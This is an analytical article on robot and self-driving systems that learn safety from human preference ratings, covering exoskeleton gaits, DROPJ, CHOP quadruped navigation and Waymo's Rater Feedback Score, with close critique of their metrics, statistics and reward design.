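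### A person inside the machine

Tucker's group has also applied preference learning to Atalante, a powered exoskeleton that walks with a person inside it. Watching a video of a gait is a poor substitute for walking in it, since the wearer is judging comfort. *POLAR*, the group's software toolbox, accepts suggestions such as "faster" as well as comparisons, but Tucker and colleagues recommend treating suggestions as less reliable. A wearer who asks for a faster gait hasn't tried it yet and may find it uncomfortable.

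The toolbox can search for a wearer's favourite gait or map how comfort changes across many gaits. Mapping requires more variety, which increases the risk of trying a bad gait, so the algorithm skips gaits that it predicts the wearer will rate as bad. It also chooses questions that should be easy to answer, comparing each new gait with a few recent ones that the wearer can still remember. These restrictions depend on estimates from earlier answers, so they can't protect a wearer from a harmful gait that the algorithm wrongly predicts they will like. The exoskeleton's controller still has to keep the person upright.

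Sometimes a person can judge how a safety system feels without another dangerous run. In *Learning Personalized Safety Interventions for Haptic Human-Robot Shared Control* (Zhang and Tron, 2026), an operator flies a drone with a control device that pushes back when the operator's command differs from the one given by a barrier function. Afterwards the operator watches a replay from the drone's viewpoint and changes the force at a few moments, perhaps asking for an earlier push near pedestrians and a gentler one near walls. Software fills in the force between those moments and adjusts the barrier function's constants to match. In simulation and hardware experiments, this brought the forces closer to what operators had asked for.

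One recorded flight is enough for many corrections, and the drone never has to fly the worse alternative. But the barrier function here only pushes on the operator's hand. The drone still follows the operator's command, so an operator who pushes through the resistance can crash it.

### Comparing imagined motions

Raters who judge by sight could also compare motions that never happened. *Safe Reward Learning from Human Preferences and Justifications* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this called DROPJ. It assumes that engineers have only recordings of the machine in use, without a simulator or a reward formula. Each recording is a series of camera images with the steering, accelerator and brake commands between them.

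The first step is to train a simulator on these recordings. One neural network learns to compress each image into a short list of numbers and to reconstruct the image from that list. A second network predicts the next list from the current one, the command, and a memory of earlier frames. Together they form a world model, which generates images of what the camera would probably show after each command.

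A person then drives inside the world model with a keyboard, and can leave the road on purpose because no real vehicle is moving. This replaces the slowest part of an earlier method, ReQueST, in which a computer searched for informative clips. In Kazantzidis and colleagues' tests, that search took more than three minutes per 50-step clip, or about 145 minutes for 45 clips. A person driving with the keyboard produced ten drives in about five minutes.

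Next, software cuts the drives into shorter clips and shows them in random pairs. The rater says whether each clip is safe, and states a preference only if both are safe. Kazantzidis and colleagues call the reason for a choice its justification. When only one clip is safe, the reward model is trained with a target of 1, meaning it should predict that raters always choose the safe clip. When both are safe, the target for the preferred clip is 0.75.

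Under the Bradley-Terry model, the best-fitting difference between the two clips' rewards is

$$\ln\left(\frac{\text{target}}{1-\text{target}}\right)$$

For a target of 0.75 this is about 1.1. For a target of 1 there is no finite value, so the rewards of the safe and unsafe clips keep moving apart for as long as training runs. This is how the method makes staying on the road matter more than driving fast. Kazantzidis and colleagues also offer a proof that their reward models prioritise safety, but it shows only that safety answers influence training more strongly. It puts no limit on how often the finished system will do something unsafe.

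If both clips are unsafe, the target is 0.5, so a light scrape and a head-on crash count as a tie. For tasks with several dangers, a fuller version has raters choose the better clip and name the most serious problem in either one. The target is then the weight engineers have set for that danger.

The last stage uses the world model again. Every four steps, the controller uses it to predict the results of 15 possible command sequences and scores those results with the reward model. It then carries out the first four commands of the best sequence.

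### Results in a racing game

Kazantzidis and colleagues tested DROPJ only in a top-down car-racing video game. Their "real world" was the original game, and they used no physical robot. Someone played 600 episodes to provide the recordings, driving mostly safely but sometimes making deliberate mistakes. Raters then judged 500 pairs of clips in about 66 minutes. The researchers tested each trained system ten times on random tracks, using a hidden score that added 10 points for each new piece of road and subtracted 1 for each step on grass or kerbs.

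The researchers compared DROPJ with several alternatives. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm with access to the hidden score reached about 2,800 points, but it made thousands of unsafe steps while learning. ReQueST used labels for individual moments, such as "good" or "unsafe", instead of comparisons. Using the same labels on clips from a person's imagined drives led to higher scores than ReQueST at every number of labels tested. With at least 20 minutes of rating, comparing these clips led to higher scores than labelling them for the same amount of time.

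Justifications made the car safer but slower. With ordinary comparisons that allowed ties, it averaged 2,423 points and spent 6.3 per cent of its steps on grass or kerbs. With justifications it averaged 2,097 points, and the share on grass fell to zero. Both differences were statistically significant. The car trained with justifications slowed down for bends, where the one trained without them sometimes cut across the grass. Justifications added less than a second to each answer.

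With a second rater's answers, the score was similar and the car again stayed off the grass. Excluding pairs that either rater skipped, the two raters disagreed on only 2 per cent of pairs with an unsafe clip, compared with 23 per cent of pairs where both clips were safe. The method tolerated many errors in pairs where both clips were safe. But when the researchers deliberately corrupted the answers about unsafe clips, DROPJ still worked to some extent until about 10 per cent of those answers were wrong, and then failed.

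The weights were difficult to set in a harder version of the game, which added potholes and other cars. Reducing the weight on collisions with cars from 1 to 0.98 led to more collisions, as expected, but the car also hit slightly more potholes, because a collision often pushed it into one. The formula for the reward gap helps explain why such a small change matters. A target of 0.98 corresponds to a gap of about 3.9, while a target of 1 puts no upper limit on the gap. Reducing the weight on grass instead produced a car that hit no other cars and very few potholes, but drove on the grass more often.

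### Dangers missing from the recordings

A world model is least reliable for events missing from its training recordings. If no recorded car hit a barrier, the model may show a car passing straight through one. A human rater could still recognise that clip as unsafe, but the controller also relies on the world model when it chooses commands. If the world model wrongly predicts that the car will stop before the barrier, the reward model scores a harmless scene, and the controller may choose a command that causes a crash.

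Kazantzidis and colleagues acknowledge this dependence on past examples and recommend including past failures and controlled unsafe events, such as a vehicle stopping gently against a foam barrier. For a danger that can't be staged, such as driving off a cliff, they would record the vehicle near the edge and treat that area as unsafe. This is sensible for dangers that engineers can name in advance, but it doesn't cover dangers they haven't thought of, and a foam barrier doesn't show what happens at high speed.

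The experiments don't test this objection directly. When the researchers reduced the number of recorded episodes from 600 to 25, the car scored lower and left the road more often, but it still broadly followed the track. With ten episodes, performance collapsed. These results show how much data the method needs for a familiar road, but not how it handles a kind of hazard missing from every recording. Raters could also skip clips in which the world model had generated something impossible. Like discarding "can't tell" answers, this may remove examples from the situations where the model is weakest.

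The claim that DROPJ visits no unsafe states during training also needs qualifying, because it covers the imagined drives but not the earlier recordings. Recording deliberate mistakes is harmless in a game but could be dangerous on a physical machine, so the method moves some of the danger to an earlier stage. It can, however, make good use of accidents that have already happened.

### What each method needs to know

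The quadruped's filter doesn't need examples of collisions, but engineers have to describe the danger in a formula and the robot has to detect it. If the camera misses a glass door, the filter has no h for it and doesn't protect the robot from it. DROPJ needs no such formula, because a rater can object to anything visible in the clip. But DROPJ has no independent filter to stop the car if the world model or the reward model is wrong.

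The two approaches could be combined, with people comparing imagined motions and a safety filter running on the finished robot. The quadruped study already did part of this by running 90 of its 120 walks in a conventional simulator, although that required a good model of the robot. Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest a laboratory navigation robot as the next test of DROPJ.

Moving people would be a harder test for both. Cosner and colleagues treated obstacles as stationary and left changing ones to future work. Suppose someone walks towards the quadruped at 1 metre per second when h is 0.2. With the outdoor setting, a filter that treats the person as stationary would still let the robot walk forwards at its top speed of 0.3 metres per second. A filter that accounted for the person's movement would require the robot to back away at about 0.5 metres per second, more than twice its top backward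 speed.

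## A walking robot trained on comparisons of possible paths

Cosner and colleagues left moving obstacles to future work. For *CHOP*, researchers at the University of Maryland sent a different four-legged robot, the Ghost Robotics Vision60, through rooms where people walked towards it. The robot navigated with an ordinary colour camera. Its policies had learned from people's choices between paths drawn on recorded camera images.

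The images come from SCAND, a public dataset of wheeled and legged robots that people steered by remote control around the University of Texas campus in Austin. Camera-based navigation policies usually learn by copying recorded paths like these. But an operator's path includes joystick wobbles, delays and personal habits, and it shows only one of the paths the robot could have taken.

### Four paths on each image

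The researchers took short stretches of the recorded drives and gave each image four candidate paths. One is the path the robot took, and two more are that path rotated to the left and to the right by random angles within a fixed range. For example, a straight 3-metre path rotated by 15 degrees ends about 0.8 metres to one side.

For the fourth path, an annotator says whether the robot should favour the left, the right or neither, and software then generates a longer or shorter path on that side. If the annotator has no preference, the software lengthens or shortens the recorded path. Every path has the same number of waypoints, so a shorter path means slowing down, and a very short one means stopping. This matters because the remote-control recordings contain few stops.

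Four paths make six pairs, and raters saw two paths at a time on the same image. They chose the safer or more appropriate one, considering clearance, collision risk, people nearby and progress towards the goal. They could also answer "both bad" or "no preference". They didn't give reasons, so the data don't record whether they chose a path because it kept clear of a pedestrian or because it was quicker. The method that Kazantzidis and colleagues tested in a racing game does record that difference.

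Eight people did the rating, and two of them judged each scene independently. They agreed 79.3 per cent of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.72. Kappa adjusts for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

Kappa is 0 when raters agree no more often than chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. Agreement of 79.3 per cent and a kappa of 0.72 imply a chance agreement of about 26 per cent. If raters had used only two answers equally often, chance agreement would have been 50 per cent and kappa only 0.59. Four answers used equally often would give 25 per cent, so the researchers probably counted all four when they calculated kappa.

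### What the million comparisons count

*CHOP* reports 187,920 scenes and 1,127,520 comparisons, exactly six per scene. But the researchers excluded every "both bad" and "no preference" answer from the training data, so the total could describe that data only if raters never gave those answers. The kappa calculation suggests that they gave them often, perhaps a third of the time or more. The total therefore seems to count every pair that could be formed from the images, and the number of usable preferences may be several hundred thousand lower.

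It doesn't seem to count individual answers either. If both raters judged all six pairs in every scene, they gave about 2.26 million answers, or roughly 280,000 each. At three seconds per answer, each person would have spent about 235 hours answering.

In *HALO*, an earlier project by the same group (Seneviratne, An and colleagues, 2025), annotators could take a shortcut by keeping their previous answers as they stepped through a recording until something in the view changed. This is a sensible way to label video, but it produces many copies of one judgment. Even without copying, the CHOP scenes are less varied than their number suggests, because they come from only 124 recordings. Each recording supplied about 1,500 scenes on average, and neighbouring frames of a slow drive look much alike.

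### Copying the winning path

The researchers used the choices to train three existing navigation policies. GNM and ViNT are neural networks trained on data from several kinds of robot. OmniVLA is a vision-language-action model, a large network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. All three predict a short series of waypoints, which a separate controller follows.

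In the simpler training method, software counts how many of its comparisons each path won and treats the path with the most wins as the correct answer for that image. Training then reduces the squared distance between the policy's path and the winner:

$$\text{loss} = \lVert \tau_\theta - \tau^* \rVert^2$$

Here τ_θ is the path the policy predicts and τ* is the winning path. Ordinary imitation uses the same loss with the recorded path as τ*.

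When paths tie, the one based on the annotator's suggestion takes priority, followed by the recorded path. If raters answer "both bad" for all six pairs, those answers don't count, so all four paths tie at zero wins and the suggested path becomes the target. Unless the researchers removed such images, the policy learned to copy a path that raters had called bad.

Squared distance causes a separate problem when there are two good ways round an obstacle. Suppose a person stands straight ahead in two nearly identical images, and the winning path passes 0.6 metres to the left in one and 0.6 metres to the right in the other. A policy that can't tell the images apart minimises its average squared error by going straight ahead, into the person. More labels wouldn't fix this if people's choices are split between the two sides.

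### Following a learned score

The other method keeps every usable choice, including those between two losing paths. The researchers used the Bradley-Terry formula to fit a reward model, which takes an image and a path and scores the path using the parts of the image relevant to each waypoint. The network isn't given the position in the image of each point on the floor, so it has to learn which parts of the image to use from the raters' choices.

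The reward model gave the higher score to the path people preferred in 87.7 per cent of comparisons in the validation data used to select the model. A version that used the whole image for every waypoint reached 84.6 per cent, though the researchers trained each version only once. The chosen model was 83.0 per cent accurate on held-out recordings.

This is higher than the 79.3 per cent agreement between raters, but it doesn't mean the model judges paths better than people do. The model was tested only on pairs with a clear winner. The agreement figure appears to include pairs where one rater chose a path and the other had no preference, which are likely to be harder to judge.

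Next, the researchers froze the reward model and trained each policy to minimise

$$\text{loss} = -R(I, \tau_\theta) + \beta\, d(\tau_\theta, \tau_{\text{ref}})$$

where R is the learned reward for a path on image I, and τ_ref is the path that the original, unmodified policy would have chosen. The distance d is half the average squared gap between matching waypoints, and β sets how heavily the training penalises that distance.

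Suppose β is 10 and the policy could gain 1 point of reward by moving every waypoint 0.4 metres to the left. Under the Bradley-Terry model, raters would prefer the new path 73 per cent of the time. The distance d is 0.08, so the penalty is 0.8 and the change is worthwhile. Moving the waypoints 0.8 metres would raise the penalty to 3.2, so the change would be worthwhile only if it increased the reward by more than 3.2 points.

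Because the reward model is a neural network, the software can calculate how a small shift in each waypoint would change the score and adjust the policy to raise it. The robot doesn't practise at any stage, so the policy is never trained on the results of its choices.

The penalty makes the policy less likely to exploit errors in the reward model. It also keeps the robot heading for its destination. Raters considered progress towards the goal, but the formula for R includes only the image and the path, so a path into a large empty space could score well even if it led away from the goal. The original policy receives the goal as an input, and the penalty keeps the new path near the original one. However, this also limits how much the new policy can correct the original's mistakes.

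### Results on recorded images

The researchers set aside 25 of the 124 recordings for an open-loop test, which scores a planned path against recorded data without a robot following it. They compared each predicted path with the laser scan taken at the same moment, and counted a near-collision when the path came within one robot's width of an obstacle.

| Policy | Near-collisions, baseline | Change after imitation | Change with learned reward |
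|---|---|---|---|
| GNM | 5,529 | −60% | −61% |
| ViNT | 5,192 | −26% | −33% |
| OmniVLA | 2,453 | −63% | −66% |

Average clearance also increased. For GNM, it rose from 2.16 metres to 2.99 with imitation and 3.03 with the learned reward. For ViNT, it rose from 2.25 metres to 2.51 with imitation and 2.60 with the learned reward.

The researchers also measured how far each predicted path was from the path people preferred. ViNT's paths averaged 0.89 metres away with the learned reward and 1.32 metres away with imitation, even though imitation trains directly for a small distance and so should have an advantage. For GNM the two methods were almost equal. Using all the comparisons therefore helped ViNT noticeably, at least in predicting what people would choose on recorded images.

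### 135 runs on a quadruped

The hardware trials took place in three indoor settings. In an open room, a person near the goal walked towards the robot. In a corridor with glass walls on one side and pillars on the other, people approached from either side. In a narrow passage between desks, two people came towards the robot one after the other, so it had to move aside twice. Each of the three policies had a baseline version, an imitation version and a learned-reward version. Each version ran five times in each setting, for a total of 135 runs.

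The baseline versions reached the goal in 9 of 45 runs, the imitation versions in 22 and the learned-reward versions in 25. These totals match the gains of 28.9 and 35.6 percentage points that the researchers report.

Five runs give little information about any one policy in one setting. A policy with a true success rate of 45 per cent would fail all five about one time in 20. Between two equally good policies, a difference as large as three successes to none would arise by chance about one time in six. Five successes to none would arise by chance less than once in 100 times, so it is much stronger evidence that one policy is better.

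Pooling all 45 runs of each version, and assuming they were independent, gives a 95 per cent interval of roughly 10 to 48 percentage points for the gain from imitation and 17 to 54 for the gain from the learned reward. Chance could easily produce the difference between 22 and 25 successes, so the hardware results don't show that either training method is better.

But runs of the same policy in the same room aren't independent, because a policy that can't handle a room tends to fail there every time. Among the baselines, OmniVLA succeeded in four of five runs in the glass corridor, GNM in three of five in the open room and ViNT in two of five between the desks. The other six combinations of policy and room had no successes. The evidence is therefore closer to nine comparisons than to 45, and those intervals are too narrow.

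A successful run wasn't necessarily safe either. If someone had to intervene to prevent contact with a moving obstacle, the researchers counted a collision, removed the obstacle and let the run continue. The robot could then reach the goal with one fewer person in its way. Interventions also depend on the operator's judgment, so comparing collision counts is fair only if the operator stepped in equally readily for every version.

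Two entries in the results have inconsistent numbers. OmniVLA in the open room is listed with a success rate of 40 per cent but an average path completion of 0.20. If two runs out of five completed the path, the average would be at least 0.40 even if the robot never moved in the other three. GNM with the learned reward in the glass corridor is listed with 1.10 collisions or interventions per run, which would mean 5.5 in five runs. These may be typing errors, or the researchers may have used a different number of runs. With so few runs, correcting one entry could visibly change an average.

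### Why fewer near-collisions didn't always mean fewer collisions

According to *CHOP*, imitation reduced collisions and interventions on hardware by 46.4 per cent. This figure is the average of the percentage changes for the three policies. The table compares those changes with the offline results.

| Policy | Offline near-collisions, baseline to imitation | Hardware collisions or interventions in 15 runs, baseline to imitation |
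|---|---|---|
| OmniVLA | 2,453 to 897 (−63%) | 11 to 1 (−91%) |
| GNM | 5,529 to 2,219 (−60%) | 18 to 8 (−56%) |
| ViNT | 5,192 to 3,848 (−26%) | 14 to 15 (+7%) |

The total number of events fell from 43 to 24, or 44 per cent, which is close to the average of the percentages. But the average obscures ViNT's lack of improvement. One extra event in 15 runs doesn't show that imitation made ViNT more dangerous, but the 26 per cent reduction offline didn't indicate that the benefit might disappear on a real robot. The researchers report a larger average reduction, 80.1 per cent, for the learned reward.

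The two measures might differ for two reasons. The laser scan in the offline test shows where people were at one moment, so a path that keeps 1 metre from a pedestrian counts as clear even if she is about to step into it. The test also scores each image separately, whereas on hardware a small error changes the next camera image, and the next prediction starts from a worse position. Seneviratne and colleagues found that their robot sometimes steered round an obstacle and then turned back into it once the obstacle had left the camera's view, though each decision might look reasonable on its own image.

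The number of events (collisions or interventions) per run depends on how far the robot gets. The baseline OmniVLA policy had no events in the open room, but it completed only about a quarter of the path on average and never reached the goal. After imitation, it covered nearly half the path and had one event in five runs. It scored worse on safety because it had spent more time near the approaching person. *CREStE*, which describes another camera-based navigation system, instead counts interventions per 100 metres, which makes it harder for a robot to score well by barely moving.

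The clearance figures from the hardware tests are even harder to interpret. In the open room, baseline ViNT averaged one collision or intervention per run, yet its reported average minimum clearance was 4.19 metres. A robot that touches someone, or that an operator stops just before it does, should have a minimum clearance close to zero. The reported figure may be the distance to the nearest obstacle averaged over the whole run. Alternatively, the person may have been outside the camera's field of view, since clearance was measured only within it.

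The open room also dominates any average across the three settings, because its distances are several times larger. With imitation, ViNT's average clearance over all three rose by 9 per cent, mainly because of the open room. Between the desks, where the robot had the least space, its clearance fell from 0.64 to 0.55 metres. In the glass corridor, the laser sensor used for the measurement may not have detected the walls, since laser light can pass through glass.

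### Would measured distance have worked as well?

The latest version of *CHOP* describes a well-controlled comparison between ordinary imitation and imitation of people's choices. Both methods start from the same policy and train on the same images, and only the target path differs. So if training on the human-chosen path leads to safer behaviour, extra images or extra training can't be the reason. The learned-reward version is a less direct comparison because it also uses a different loss.

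However, an earlier version of the paper describes the baselines differently, as the policies in their "original pretrained form" with no further training on SCAND. Yet their offline results are identical to those in the latest version, including the near-collision results. If the earlier description is correct, some of the improvement may come from training on SCAND images. The researchers would need to confirm which baseline produced the numbers before anyone could credit the whole gain to human choices.

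Even a perfectly matched baseline wouldn't show that people were needed. The recordings include laser scans, so a program could have measured the clearance of the same four paths and selected the widest one that still made progress. Training on those choices, with the same images and loss, might do just as well on near-collisions, which the researchers measured with the same kind of scan. *CHOP* doesn't test this.

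Seneviratne and colleagues came closer to it with HALO, although their annotators never compared two paths. For each image, annotators answered five yes-or-no questions: whether the robot could turn left, turn right, slow down or speed up, and whether it was in danger or behaving poorly. Software used the answers to rank 25 combinations of speed and turning rate around a reference movement. The reference was normally the operator's action, but if an annotator reported danger, the software used a slower, sharper turn instead. A reward model then learned from the rankings using an extension of the Bradley-Terry formula.

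The researchers trained one policy with this reward and another with a hand-written formula that penalised getting close to obstacles detected by laser. They tested both on a wheeled Clearpath Husky robot, with ten runs in each of three settings. The policy trained on human answers succeeded in 80, 90 and 80 per cent of runs, compared with 50, 10 and 0 per cent for the one trained with the formula.

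It isn't clear that human feedback explains this difference. A conventional planner that used laser distances directly, without any learning, succeeded in 80 and 100 per cent of runs in the first two settings. Measured distance was therefore enough to navigate there, and the policy trained on the reward formula may have failed because the formula's weights were badly chosen. The formula also penalised sudden changes of movement, a term missing from the published version of the human-based reward, so the two rewards differed in more than how they treated obstacles. The training algorithm mattered too, because with another one the same human-based reward led to success in only 10, 70 and 10 per cent of runs.

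In the third setting, a hallway with glass walls, the conventional planner failed every time because its laser didn't detect the glass. People can often recognise a glass wall in a photograph from reflections, frames or door handles, and their answers can teach a camera-based policy to avoid it. An automatic rater relying on laser scans would also miss the glass and label a path through it as clear.

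## Rating a driverless car's possible manoeuvres

The people who judged the quadruped's paths saw each pair on a single still image. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, gave its raters the whole recording, including what happened next, and asked them to score manoeuvres instead of choosing between them. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting public dataset, which is used to test driving policies in rare situations, such as a flock of birds on the road or a rider falling off a scooter.

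The dataset has 4,021 recordings of 20 seconds each, with 2,037 for training, 479 for validation and 1,505 for testing. Software searched Waymo's driving logs for unusual events, and people then removed ordinary driving from its selection. In one batch of 6.4 million miles, the software kept 6,888 miles and people kept about 30 per cent of those, or roughly 0.03 per cent of the total. Waymo's *Vision-based End-to-End Driving*, the web page for a public competition on the dataset, gives 0.003 per cent, which looks like a misplaced decimal point.

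A policy receives images from eight cameras, the car's movements over the previous 4 seconds, and an instruction to go left, right or straight on. It outputs a plan listing the positions the car should reach over the next 5 seconds, but no car follows the plan.

### From 64 motions to three

A rater first watches the recording and picks the critical moment, the earliest frame in which the event is visible. Raters are also told to choose a frame where the car has already begun to respond, for instance by braking. Xu and colleagues wanted to avoid a bias from the car's earlier motion. But the policy receives the car's recent speed and acceleration, so its input may already contain evidence that braking was the right response. A good plan from that moment therefore doesn't show that the policy would have detected the hazard without this evidence.

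A motion-prediction model then generates up to 64 possible motions. Software sorts them by driving decision, such as slowing down or changing lane, and takes a sample from each group, typically the leftmost, middle and rightmost. Usually fewer than 12 remain. The rater selects three of these, including at least one example of good driving, and scores each from 0 to 10.

The rating tool shows a map, the camera images and every labelled road user. Raters can move forwards in time to see how each motion fits with what the other road users did. This helps them spot collisions that a still image wouldn't show, but it also gives them information the policy can't have. If a child at the kerb stays there throughout the recording, a rater who knows this may mark slowing down as unnecessary, though a careful driver would have slowed. The recorded road users also can't react to a new motion, so a van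 that stopped for Waymo's car still stops when the car takes a different path.

### What a safety fault costs

Every motion starts with 10 points. Raters deduct 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for a fault in braking or efficiency. The safety criterion covers collisions, near-misses and other unsafe conditions. Xu and colleagues treat 6 as the lowest score for a safe and feasible motion.

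| Faults | Score before any discretionary deduction |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| Unnecessary braking | 9 |
| Unnecessary braking and hesitant progress | 8 |
| One safety fault | 8 |
| One safety fault and one legal fault | 6 |
| One fault on each of the five criteria | 2 |

A motion with a single safety fault therefore scores 8, well above the threshold for safe driving, and one that is both unsafe and illegal can still reach that threshold. The rubric lets raters deduct more for severity only when a motion has several faults. In practice, crashes probably scored lower, because a collision often also involves a late reaction or a traffic offence, and many of the motions that raters ranked third scored below 6.

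A policy trained on these scores earns the same reward for an unsafe motion as for one that merely brakes too much and drives too slowly. If the slower motion also reacts late, its score falls to 6, and training favours the unsafe one. In one of Waymo's examples, the best available motion, proceeding carefully through a junction shared with a cable car, scored 8.

NAVSIM, another driving benchmark, calculates its score automatically and multiplies by safety instead of subtracting for it. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, give the formula as

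$$\text{PDMS} = NC \times DAC \times \frac{5\,TTC + 2\,C + 5\,EP}{12}$$

NC falls to zero if the car causes a collision, and DAC falls to zero if it leaves the drivable area. If either is zero, the car gets no points for time to collision (TTC), comfort (C) or progress (EP). Xu and colleagues reject this formula for rare situations, because leaving the road may be the right way to avoid a crash and software can't easily compute a collision with a flock of birds. But raters could supply the multiplier by first saying whether a motion is safe, as they did for the racing game in DROPJ. An unsafe motion would then get zero.

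### The Rater Feedback Score

A policy's plan will rarely match any of the three rated motions exactly. The Rater Feedback Score gives it the score of a motion it closely follows and reduces that score as it moves further away. Software compares positions at 3 seconds and at 5 seconds, using

$$\text{score} = s \times 0.1^{\max(e-1,\;0)}, \qquad e = \max\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{lng}}}{\tau_{\text{lng}}},\; \frac{\Delta_{\text{lat}}}{\tau_{\text{lat}}}\right)$$

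Here s is the rater's score for the motion. The two Δ values are the plan's distances from that motion along the direction of travel and to the side, and the two τ values are the tolerances in those directions. If the rated motion starts at 11 metres per second (about 40 kilometres per hour) or more, the tolerances are 4 metres along the direction of travel and 1 metre to the side at 3 seconds, and 7.2 and 1.8 metres at 5 seconds. They shrink at lower starting speeds, to half these values below 1.4 metres per second.

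Suppose raters scored one motion 8, and at 3 seconds the policy's plan is 2 metres behind it and 1.2 metres to its left. The plan is off by half the tolerance along the road and 1.2 times the tolerance sideways, so e is 1.2. The score is 8 × 0.1^0.2, or about 5. If e were 1.3, the score would be about 4. The software repeats this for all three motions, keeps the highest result, averages the values for 3 and 5 seconds, and raises anything below 4 to 4.

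Because of the steep drop in score, a plan that misses a faultless motion by 1.1 times the tolerance scores 7.9 in training, slightly less than the 8 given to a plan that accurately follows a motion with one safety fault.

Within the tolerance, the score doesn't depend on where the obstacles are. Suppose a car is travelling at 11 metres per second, and the best motion brakes and stops 3 metres short of a pedestrian. A plan that puts the car 3 metres further on than the best motion after 3 seconds, and 6 metres further on after 5 seconds, is within both tolerances. It gets the full 10 points, even though it drives through where the pedestrian is standing. Waymo made the tolerance along the road four times as large as the sideways one because depth estimates from cameras are uncertain. This is fair to a policy that relies on cameras, but it doesn't make the plan safer.

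The floor of 4 makes sense for a plan that differs from all three rated motions, because it may be a good manoeuvre that no rater selected. But a plan also gets a 4 if it turns right where every rated motion turns left, or if it copies a motion rated 0, so a harmless alternative and a head-on crash can both score 4.

Waymo's competition page describes a slightly different rule, in which the software uses only the closest rated motion and applies the floor only to plans outside every tolerance. A plan that follows a motion rated 2 would then get 2, less than it would get for missing all three motions. *GGDriver* (2026), which presents another driving policy, gives the score's range as 4 to 10, which fits the version in the paper by Xu and colleagues.

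### Distance from the recorded drive

The older way to score a plan is to measure its average distance from the path the car took in the recording. This penalises good alternatives. If the recorded car passed a stopped bus and the policy's plan is to wait behind it, the distance is large, even though raters might have thought waiting was just as good.

Xu and colleagues compared the two measures for 19 policies submitted by research groups and found that they were only mildly related. A policy called WayNet had one of the smallest average distances but a lower rater score than most, while one called HMVLM had a larger average distance than many but a rater score near the top.

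These distances may not be measured from the recorded path. Waymo defines the competition's distance measure as the gap between the plan and the highest-rated motion. If the 19 figures use that definition, they show that staying near the highest-rated motion on average doesn't guarantee a high score. This is possible because the score depends on only two moments, falls quickly outside the tolerance, and gives credit for following other well-rated motions.

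### Training on 479 rated scenes

Waymo released the raters' scores only for the 479 validation scenes, 1,437 scores in all. *Poutine* (Rowe, de Schaetzen et al., 2025) used these scores to train a policy directly on the Rater Feedback Score. They are far fewer than the comparisons used to train the quadruped's policies.

Poutine-Base began as a general 3-billion-parameter model that takes in images and text. The researchers trained it to copy 83 hours of ordinary driving in Japan and 11 hours of rare situations from Waymo, along with captions in which a larger AI model explained each manoeuvre. It had learned nothing from the raters at this stage.

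The next stage used an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization. For each scene, the policy generated eight plans and software scored them. The algorithm then raised the probability of plans that scored above the group's average and lowered the probability of those below it. A penalty kept the policy from changing too much. The training took 12 hours on four graphics processors.

The algorithm compares each plan's score with the group's average, so the effect of a safety fault depends on the other plans. Suppose five of the eight plans miss every rated motion and get 4, two follow a motion with one safety fault and get 8, and one follows a faultless motion and gets 10. The average is 5.75, so training makes the two plans with the safety fault more probable, along with the faultless one. Once most plans score 10, an 8 is below average and training discourages it. If all eight plans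 follow the unsafe motion, or all eight score 4, their scores are equal and the ratings have no effect on training.

### How much the ratings added

The final Poutine came first in the 2025 competition, scoring 7.99 on the hidden test scenes compared with 7.91 for Poutine-Base. The gain of 0.08 is roughly equivalent to removing one safety fault in every 25 scenes, or raising about 20 of the 1,505 scenes from 4 to 10. These equivalents are rough because they count every scene equally, whereas the official score averages over 11 types of scenario. Waymo's baseline policy gained the same amount on a different set of test scenes when Xu and colleagues gave it more cameras.

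Rowe and colleagues give no margin of error for the gain. If scores vary between scenes with a standard deviation of 2 points, which is plausible on a scale from 4 to 10, an average over 1,505 scenes is uncertain by about 0.1 either way. Comparing two policies on the same scenes is more precise, but we would need the individual scores to know how much more. The improvement may be real, but it is too small for us to assume so.

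Training on the ratings had little room to improve the validation score. Before that training, Poutine-Base scored 8.12 on the validation scenes, and the drives in the original recordings scored 8.13. Rowe and colleagues describe those drives as expert driving, but according to Xu and colleagues, the recordings mix human driving with driving by Waymo's software. A similar average score doesn't mean Poutine-Base drives as safely, because the recorded car completed its manoeuvre on a real road, whereas Poutine-Base only had to predict positions within a few metres of a rated motion.

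Other changes had larger effects. Poutine-Base's validation score was 7.95 without the Japanese driving and 7.94 without the captions. The general model with no driving training scored 5.59. Poutine-Base scored 0.21 lower on the test scenes than on the validation scenes, a drop more than twice the size of the gain from ratings. The test scenes include cities that don't appear in the other two sets, which may have made them harder.

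Rowe and colleagues checked for overfitting by training on 416 of the rated scenes and testing on the other 63. The score on those 63 scenes rose whether or not the policy was trained with the Japanese data. This is evidence that the policy learned something general, but 63 scenes across 11 types average fewer than six per type. Assuming the same spread of 2 points, an average over 63 scenes is uncertain by about 0.5, six times the gain on the official test. The final policy trained on all 479 scenes, so only the hidden test could check it fairly.

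Xu and colleagues credit Poutine's success partly to training on the rater score. They contrast it with AutoVLA, which used distance from a path as its reward and scored 7.56. That comparison isn't controlled, because the two policies also learned from different driving data and captions. Poutine-Base scored 7.91 before it used any ratings, so the ratings account for less than a fifth of the difference between Poutine and AutoVLA.

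### Scores up to late 2026

Waymo's *Challenges* page lists no formal competition for 2026, but the leaderboard remains open and scores have kept rising slowly. *DriveMA* (2026) describes a policy that was also trained on the 479 rated scenes with the Rater Feedback Score as its reward. The larger version of that policy scored 8.08 on the hidden test. In October 2026, Seo and Joa reported 8.14 in *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?*. They believe this score, 0.15 above Poutine's, is the highest published result.

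Policies that don't use reinforcement learning score almost as high. *NativeDrive* (2026) reports a score of 7.86 and calls it the best among the methods it lists that don't use reinforcement learning, although Poutine-Base had already reached 7.91.

Seo and Joa trained a small controller for an existing driving model, Alpamayo 1.5, which writes out its reasoning before it plans. The controller decides how strongly that reasoning should influence the plan, and the model itself stays unchanged. The controller learned from 120 rated scenes, and on 358 others it raised the rater score from 8.24 to 8.30. When they instead used the rater score to fine-tune the part of the model that generates plans, the score on those 358 scenes fell to 8.19. Fine-tuning on a small set of ratings can therefore make a model slightly worse on scenes it hasn't seen, even by the measure it was trained on.

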